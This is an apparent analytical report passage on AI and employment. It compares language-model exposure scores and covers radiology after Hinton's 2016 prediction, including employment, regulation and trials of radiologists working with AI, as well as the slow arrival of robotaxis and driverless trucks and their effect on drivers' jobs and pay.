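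Clerical work is a visible exception to the reversal. Telemarketers, switchboard operators, brokerage clerks and proofreaders score high on both the 2013 measure and Copilot use. Of the 36 high-risk occupations in the Chicago Fed's sample, 15 also rank near the top for Copilot use. The median change in employment was −7 per cent for those 15 and −2 per cent for the other 21, which are nearly all manual. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and several of the 15 had been shrinking since well before chatbots were available. Still, jobs that appear exposed to both older software and language models seem more likely to decline than jobs that score high on only one measure.

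### How far the count depends on the measure

The newer scores involve a choice similar to the 0.7 cut-off. Eloundou's group sorted tasks into those a chatbot could speed up by itself, those it could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images, and those it could not speed up enough to count. Tasks in the first category score 1, those in the last score 0, and those in the middle usually score a half. If a job spends 40 per cent of its time on the first category, 40 per cent on the middle one and 20 per cent on the last, its exposure is 0.4 when middle tasks score 0, 0.6 when they score a half and 0.8 when they score 1. Data cannot settle which score is right, because the choice is about how much to count software that nobody has built yet.

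Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how the choice affects the totals. They gave seven openly available language models recent news, research and facts about working conditions, and had the models rate all 18,796 combinations of occupation and task in O*NET. They then counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. One version of their index gives the seven models equal weight, and the other weights them to fit records of what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for.

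| Credit for the middle category | Eloundou's scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Eloundou's own ratings give anywhere from 5.5 million to 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on this choice, which also determines whether the fitted index counts more exposed workers than hers or fewer. The models' inputs also affect the count. When Mouchel and his co-authors removed the news, the research, the facts about working conditions and an instruction to break each task into steps, the equal-weight index put 69 million workers above the line at half credit, compared with 39 million in the table. Fitting the index to Claude use is also problematic, because a task may be missing from the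 records if the people who do it prefer another AI product or if few people in that occupation have tried AI.

Rankings hold up better than totals. When the middle category gets half credit, the fitted index and Eloundou's 2023 scores rank occupations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but this drops to 0.54 when that category gets none. Scores for individual occupations can still differ widely. Mouchel and colleagues put court reporters at 0.21, compared with 0.96 in the 2023 scores, and general paediatricians at 0.05, compared with 0.48. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026 to decide which workers count as exposed in studies of employment, so a study may put court reporters in its "most exposed" group only because of a rating GPT-4 gave three years earlier.

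## Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans, mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already", a qualification that The New Republic quotes but some retellings omit. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts the ten-year deadline at November 2026.

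### What Hinton claimed

Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it. Hinton gave no figure for jobs, but his advice makes sense only as a forecast about employment. A US radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who started one in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected machines to outperform radiologists, and his advice implied that nobody would need her.

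Hinton has since narrowed his claim. According to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), he wrote in an email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a later interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he remembered predicting that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. That is a stronger claim than the original, because doctors could keep reading scans even if software did it better. He now expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. He attributed part of his mistake to basing his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

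The technical claim was partly right. Deep learning matched radiologists on some common images well before the deadline. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a chest X-ray model from 2019 was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participating radiologists.

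How AI compares with radiologists at reading mammograms depends on the kind of test. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, AI rated the one with cancer as more suspicious 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for radiologists. But those radiologists were reading a test set. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening programmes, the two did about equally well.

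Each of these tests covers a specific question about a specific kind of image. Hinton's prediction was right for some kinds of image reading but much too early for image reading as a whole, as he now accepts.

### Employment, pay and vacancies

The employment claim failed. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Mousa gives $520,000, which is 48 per cent above the 2015 average and probably comes from the previous year's survey. Neither increase is adjusted for inflation. US residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469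 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Press accounts often mention the Mayo Clinic, whose radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since 2016 to more than 400. The national figures are better evidence, because Mayo is one famous hospital group and its radiology staff has grown more than five times as fast as the profession.

Head count alone is a weak test of whether AI has reduced demand for radiologists, because the number of training places limits how many there can be. Lower demand would probably have reduced pay and vacancies first, while the number at work might have stayed level for years. But pay rose, and vacancies are plentiful. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26 per cent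 over 30 years, though a forecast over that long a period could prove wrong.

Much of the demand is unrelated to AI. The US population has aged, and the Affordable Care Act gave more people health insurance. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York, reports that older people get scans at least twice as often as everyone else, and that emergency doctors order many scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits.

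Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal article that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Ageing probably explains less of this growth than people assume. The share of Americans over 65 has risen from roughly 15 to 18 per cent since 2016. If they have twice as many scans per head as younger people, that change raises scans per head across the population by less than 3 per cent. If they have three times as many, the rise is still under 5 per cent. Population growth and wider insurance account for some of the remaining growth, but doctors must also be ordering more scans for similar patients.

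Long before AI, demand for scans grew as radiologists became more productive. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT. Mousa reports that US imaging per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, without a matching increase in visits to doctors. Wider insurance cannot explain that growth, since the figure covers only insured patients. Results came back in about half the time, and doctors began ordering whole-body CT scans that they had once reserved for exceptional injuries.

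AI may be having a similar effect now, since scanner makers use it to take images faster. Both Hinton and Quiroz-Gutierrez credit it with some of the extra demand, though neither says how much. Use of AI was also still limited. One 2024 estimate found that 48 per cent of radiologists used it at all, and about 30 per cent of US radiologists used it routinely in 2025. The employment record is good evidence that AI has not displaced radiologists so far, but much weaker evidence that it has created work for them.

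### Why hospitals still need a person to read the scan

Most radiology models do one task on one type of image, such as checking chest CTs for lung nodules. To use AI for a full day's work, Mousa explains, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and ask each the right question. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but a minority of Americans' scans. These narrow models can also misread things that any doctor would recognise. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

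Models also lose accuracy when used at a new hospital. Developers train them on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, often from a single hospital, and another hospital may have different scanners, settings and patients. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. Of the models with a reported number of test sites in 2024, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. A careful hospital therefore has to check a model on its own patients before relying on it, even if the model has done well elsewhere.

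The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a higher bar for software that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool, which a doctor uses while reading the scan, only has to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few to pass. It is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, needs two photographs of a set resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the quality is poor. An autonomous system for this disease can work well within such limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which one such system detected 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of people without the disease. Mousa adds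 that a company needs new approval whenever it retrains its model, so the version in hospitals tends to be behind the best available.

Malpractice insurers also have reason to be cautious, because diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts and a software fault can harm many patients before anyone notices. Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. The company behind IDx-DR addresses this by accepting liability itself, provided the clinic has followed the label's instructions.

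Medicare and Medicaid, the two large US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. These payment rules make the final read a bottleneck task, and it would remain one even if the software never made a mistake.

### If AI did all the image reading

A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues had ordered. If AI did all the interpretation, the other 64 per cent of their work would still need a person, so each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as many cases. By the employment formula given earlier, the number of jobs would be 0.64^(1 − ε) times its old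 level.

The result is different for radiologists who do little except read images. One reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely, with almost no patients and little contact with other doctors. As a rough guide to their time, Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, estimates in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that reporting used to take 75 to 80 per cent of a radiologist's day. The second row below is only a test of how much the answer can change, because Chang sells software that speeds up reporting, and reporting includes dictation as well as looking at images.

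| Type of radiologist | Share of hours AI takes over | Maximum output per person | Employment if ε = 0.5 | Employment if ε = 1 | Employment if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff, 2012 study | 36% | 1.56 times | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Mostly reading, assumed | 80% | 5 times | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.24 |

If demand responds weakly to price, hospitals lose a fifth of their radiologist jobs, and remote reading loses more than half. Once AI could do all the reading and the rules allowed it, someone who only reads scans, like Hinton's former student, would have no work left, however strongly demand responded to price. The total number of radiologists could therefore stay steady while jobs that consist only of reading scans disappeared.

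The gains in the last column are probably too high, because the price of a scan also covers the scanner and the staff who run it. If the radiologist's time makes up a third of the price, saving 36 per cent of that time cuts the price by only 12 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 0.78 of its old level instead of rising to 1.25. However, insured patients rarely pay the full price, and experience with digital images suggests that doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. If AI shortens the wait, demand could grow by more than the change in price implies.

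### Trials of radiologists with AI

Doctors have to stay involved for now, so AI's effect depends on how well they work with it. Their early record with it was poor. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors with the software did better than doctors without it. Medicare began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read this way, and by 2010 doctors used the software on about 74 per cent of US mammograms.

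The benefit disappeared in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20 per cent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In a smaller trial in 2004, 20 specialists read mammograms with the computer's prompts and another group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68 per cent for the other group. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the use of the software in 2018.

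Modern software has done much better in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, an increase of about 29 per cent. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent.

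Finding more cancers at screening is less useful if the software misses dangerous ones. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| MASAI final results | With AI | Two radiologists |
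|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 per cent difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more. So the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure and may well be better. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or whether the extra cancers detected at screening would ever have caused harm.

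Nearly all the saving in work comes from dropping the second reader. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the trial sent about 90 per cent of mammograms to a single radiologist. That alone cuts readings per 100 women from 200 to 110, or by 45 per cent. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

The saving is also small compared with the whole job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and reading times from 15 of them. In 2024, two radiologists read each of about 247,000 screening examinations, but the readings were so quick that they took up only 9 per cent of the radiologists' working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5 per cent. This may be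 an overestimate, because Hovda and colleagues allowed a minute per reading and the median was 25 seconds. If using AI also raised the share of women called back for further tests from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the additional appointments would take more time than the AI saved.

Agarwal and colleagues studied why using an accurate model may not make doctors more accurate. They recruited 227 radiologists through remote-reading companies and had them read chest X-rays with no other information, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. They measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. On average, the clinical history improved diagnoses but the AI predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than most of the participants. High-confidence predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse.

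The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by too little. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely to appear if the disease is present as if it is absent, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The AI's prediction then provides evidence of the same strength. If that evidence is new, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If it comes from the same shadow, the probability is still 50 per cent, and a radiologist who says 80 has counted the shadow twice.

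Agarwal and colleagues show that this double counting can make the AI's help harmful, though underweighting the AI would not do so by itself. They calculate that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to AI alone. This result, like tests in other fields, casts doubt on the common view that people and AI will work best together. Training might change it, though long experience may not be enough. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists, found that neither years in the job nor experience with AI tools reliably predicted who benefited.

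Hospital data suggest that radiologists do change their behaviour as they use AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in one US health system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or become less careful. Patients' death rates stayed about the same.

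The number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI improved the workflow. But total scans rose by only 16 per cent. If both figures cover the same period, about 40 per cent fewer radiologists were reading such scans in a typical month, so the hospital may simply have given the scans to a smaller group. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's work, so the increase is weak evidence about overall productivity.

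### Moves towards autonomous reading

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The certification covers only organised screening programmes, not patients with symptoms, and every mammogram the AI does not clear still goes to at least one radiologist (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara already had certification for AI as an independent second reader of mammograms that a person also reads.

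Vara says about 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large. It says the algorithm's accuracy was a smaller obstacle than having to show that the company could detect a drop in performance after installation, for example when a clinic bought new equipment. Vara built a system that monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if the results move outside set limits. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately, and some national guidelines do not allow it.

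There is less evidence for this mode than for the one MASAI tested. Constantin points out that Vara's main study, with more than 460,000 women in Germany, tested a different way of using the software. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that applied another company's AI to about 31,000 past examinations. Letting AI clear the low-risk ones would have cut human reading by about 70 per cent and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Across Norway's whole programme, that would be about 42 missed cancers a year. AI might offset some of these misses by finding cancers that radiologists overlook.

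US regulators have not gone as far. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough device" designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts the text of the report. The designation can speed up the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the product, and a radiologist still has to finish the draft. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) links the product to outpatients' wait for an interpretation, which more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. Drafting tools already on sale save a modest amount of time. Rad AI says its product, which writes a report's conclusions, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

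### Does radiology predict what will happen to other jobs?

Few workers have a radiologist's legal protection, which is an obvious objection to the now common use of radiology as a reason not to worry about AI and jobs. A hospital cannot replace its radiologists with software without losing insurance payments and risking lawsuits. The reader who raised remote work under Mousa's essay also argued that regulation and payment rules explain what happened to radiologists better than growing demand does, and that software developers, who have no such protection, should expect a different outcome.

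Gans takes the opposite view and thinks that, since radiologists are thriving, people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. He compares the profession to a canary in a coal mine, which may die for reasons other than gas, but while it lives the miners can be sure the air is safe. Radiology was at clear risk because its images were digital and its task suited deep learning, and about three-quarters of the medical AI products that the FDA has approved are for radiology.

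This argument works only if radiologists face the same risk of being replaced by AI as other workers. If licensing would have kept them employed however good AI became, their continued employment is weak evidence of what will happen to translators or programmers.

The rules require a physician's final read, but they do not prevent her from using AI to do it much faster. If the software were so reliable that she could check each result in a few seconds, hospitals could handle the same number of scans with far fewer radiologists, but that hasn't happened. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which findings are false. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI adds work and forces him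 to make more decisions every day. Besides the law, then, narrow tools, false alarms and the other two-thirds of the job have helped protect radiologists' jobs, and similar obstacles may protect workers without a licence. The legal and practical obstacles are hard to separate completely, because a doctor who may face a lawsuit will check the software more carefully than she otherwise would.

Mousa expects AI to increase human work at first in jobs with varied tasks, serious consequences for mistakes and demand that grows as the service gets cheaper. She contrasts these with content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram. Hinton now makes a similar distinction. He expects people to have more scans as scans get cheaper, but he doesn't think they will make many more calls about their bills. He therefore still predicts that AI will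 replace the workers who answer those calls.

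## Taxi and truck drivers

Once a regulator allows a car on the road with nobody in it, no task inside the car is left for a person, whereas the law still requires a radiologist to make the final read. Around 2017, many companies expected driverless cars within a few years, and forecasters concluded that millions of driving jobs would disappear. Driverless taxis arrived later than promised, but the predicted job losses have not shown up in national figures.

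### Four forecasts and a misquotation

The companies building autonomous vehicles made the boldest technical forecasts. According to the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), the most optimistic of them expected fully autonomous vehicles to be in regular use within three to five years, or by 2022 at the latest. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but most American cities still had no such service in 2022.

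The think tank RethinkX forecast the largest job losses. HERE's *Debate worth having* quotes its May 2017 report, *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030*, as saying that self-driving vehicles could eliminate five million US jobs, including those of 3.5 million truck drivers. The report's title implies that this would happen by 2030.

Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, estimated in 2017 that bus, taxi and truck drivers could lose 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year. There were about four million such drivers in 2014, according to The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Could Steal 300,000 American Jobs a Year, Goldman Sachs Says*. FreightWaves, a trucking news site, noted that Goldman did not expect losses on this scale until about 2042. Like retellings of the 47 per cent figure, 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018) was more alarming than the original,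 saying that the switch would happen "slowly over the next decade".

The same article also included a contrasting forecast. The American Trucking Associations, which represents employers, estimated the shortage of drivers at 48,000 in 2017 and expected it to reach 175,000 by 2025.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cited by the Center for Global Policy Solutions: driverless vehicles in regular use | 2020–2022 | Missed, then came true in some cities |
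| RethinkX: five million jobs could go | 2030 | Undecided, far off course |
| Goldman Sachs: 300,000 jobs a year | About 2042 | Undecided |
| Goldman Sachs as retold by 24/7 Wall St. | About 2028 | Undecided, far off course |
| American Trucking Associations: 175,000 too few drivers | 2025 | Right that drivers would stay in demand, size of shortage doubtful |

A table in the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* also lists 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs as "threatened". This is an exposure estimate with no date attached, so it cannot be scored.

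### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This is Waymo's own analysis, but small errors in the comparison could not explain such a large difference. The distance is too short to compare deaths, because at the US average of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes.

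Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from them after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) also reports a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles, and says the problem had persisted despite a restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, but its service on city streets is unaffected. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered freeway rides in five areas, out of the 15 metropolitan areas counted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

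Competitors are further behind. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro began tests without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November and plan to open the service to the public in early 2027, according to *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026).

China's largest robotaxi operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide are also expanding paid driverless rides (EconoTimes' *China Expands Driverless Robotaxis and Medical Drone Routes* (2026)). Baidu's chief, Robin Li, says Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times that of human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026)), though he is describing his own company's product. Morgan Stanley thinks China could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu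 launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The world had about 8,000 at the end of 2025, so China's fleet would have to grow by more than 60 per cent a year for a decade. The world's fleet grew faster than that in 2025, when it more than doubled.

Driverless freight is at a much earlier stage. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, a leading US developer, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026. Four or five long-haul drivers would cover that distance in a year at 100,000 miles each. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026, and the carrier Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网.

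### Drivers' employment and pay

Truck driving employment grew throughout the period in which the job was predicted to disappear. This extends Handel's findings on truck drivers and other threatened occupations, which ran up to 2018. The 2015 figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*, and the 2025 figures are from WageDex, which republishes the bureau's data.

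| US heavy truck drivers | May 2015 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,678,280 | 2,062,040 | +23% |
| Median annual pay, not adjusted for inflation | $40,260 | $58,640 | +46% |

Truckers' median pay rose 29.6 per cent from 2019 to 2025, compared with 24.5 per cent for the typical occupation. Employers evidently had to compete for drivers, but the severe and growing shortage that the American Trucking Associations predicted should have raised pay faster.

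Employment of taxi and ride-hailing drivers is much harder to track. The official count for May 2015 was 180,960 "taxi drivers and chauffeurs", and the Economic Policy Institute separately lists 364,000 self-employed drivers of all kinds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* page gives 204,200 taxi drivers for 2025, but that count now includes ride-hailing and self-employed drivers and excludes chauffeurs, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 2015 count.

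Median pay for taxi drivers was $42,100 in 2025, but the survey behind that figure leaves out the self-employed, who hold 86 per cent of the jobs. The figure therefore covers about 29,000 people and hardly anyone who drives for Uber or Lyft. The bureau projects 12 per cent more taxi drivers by 2035, which it attributes mainly to demand for ride-hailing, and it does not mention robotaxis in its explanation.

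There are still too few robotaxis to noticeably change the national number of drivers. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week, half a million weekly rides would take about 6,250 drivers, or 3 per cent of the official count.

### In the cities where robotaxis operate

Those rides are concentrated in a few places. The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Human drivers may have lost less work than that, since some passengers would otherwise have walked, driven or taken a bus.

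The best available data on gig drivers' earnings come from Gridwise, a company that tracks their trips and pay. Its January report (Gridwise Analytics, 2026) compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the country as a whole. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 per cent in the five cities and by 2.6 per cent nationwide. Hourly pay before tips fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose by about 2 per cent nationally.

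Later data complicate this. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that San Francisco drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years before. The median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the whole difference, their pay per ride rose by about a tenth. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to keep drivers from leaving, or to compete with Waymo without raising fares. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the fee rate barely changed, and drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh's (2026) *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, which uses Gridwise's data.

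Gridwise says it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Quarterly earnings can also rise because some drivers have quit and the rest get more hours, which would be displacement even though average earnings rose. A drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*), but the union has an obvious interest in the question. On balance, robotaxis have probably taken some trips from human drivers, with an effect on pay that differs from city to city.

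When self-employed drivers lose work to automation, they wait longer between passengers rather than being laid off, and some eventually quit. Trips per hour should therefore fall well before any official job count does.

### Why it took so long

Rare situations are one reason. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles, a car meets a situation it cannot handle. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every eight years, but Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 and would have met 333. Construction closures and police traffic breaks are much more common than that. The cars also still need help with ordinary trips. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff assisted them 161,824 times that quarter, or once every 206 miles.

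Regulators approve driverless taxi services one place at a time, and they can withdraw that approval. California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. Waymo's first pause in freeway service lasted from May to the end of July, and the service then returned gradually. Waymo's rides in the state averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 per cent below June, then reached a record 357,000 a week in September.

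A robotaxi company also has to pay for the car, fuel and maintenance, which an Uber driver normally covers. The writer Cory Doctorow thinks this makes the business financially unworkable (Doctorow (2026), in *Uber’s labor crash*). Gridwise Analytics cites projections by S&P Global that robotaxis will probably have to charge close to $1 a mile to be profitable on a large scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers. But 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, so at $1 per passenger mile it would collect only about 52 cents for each mile driven. S&P does not expect robotaxis to overtake human ride-hailing in the United States until about 2041.

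Aurora aims to charge trucking companies at least 85 cents a mile for its driving system. A trucker on median pay who drives 100,000 miles a year earns 59 cents a mile before benefits. Companies would therefore recover the cost of the system mainly by running trucks during the hours when the law requires a human driver to rest. Aurora expects its newest hardware to cost less than half as much as the previous version.

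Finally, drivers have tasks besides driving. Truckers inspect the vehicle, secure the load, deal with warehouse staff and sometimes unload. Taxi drivers lift luggage, operate wheelchair ramps and keep the car clean. "It's easy to forget about all the other pieces", says Leah Kaplan, a researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). These tasks slow automation, but someone who is not in the vehicle can do most of them. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars.

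### Late or wrong

A forecast that misses its deadline has failed, even if it comes true later. But what people should learn from the failure depends on whether it does. The predicted event is still coming if the forecaster misjudged only the speed, but it may never happen if he misjudged how the job or the market works.

Anyone can defend a failed forecast by calling it late. Doctorow uses the phrase "premature truth" for false claims that technology executives excuse by saying they will soon be true. A reasonable test is whether the predicted change has started to happen in the way the forecaster described. Driverless taxis meet this test, because members of the public pay to ride in them with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo's California rides in September were up 50 per cent on a year earlier. The loss of millions of driving jobs does not meet it yet, since trucking, where forecasters expected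 most of the losses, has added almost 400,000 jobs.

Whether automation is late or the forecasts were wrong can make little practical difference to someone choosing a career. A person who stayed out of trucking in 2017 because of these forecasts gave up nine years of work in a growing occupation. A 25-year-old who starts now has more reason to worry, since she would hope to still be driving in the 2060s.

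### When nobody is needed in the vehicle

Past employment is a poor guide to future employment because the savings from automation jump when a job's last human task is automated. A truck that steers itself for 99 per cent of a trip still needs a paid driver in the cab, and the carrier saves that wage only when the truck can make the whole trip without a driver.

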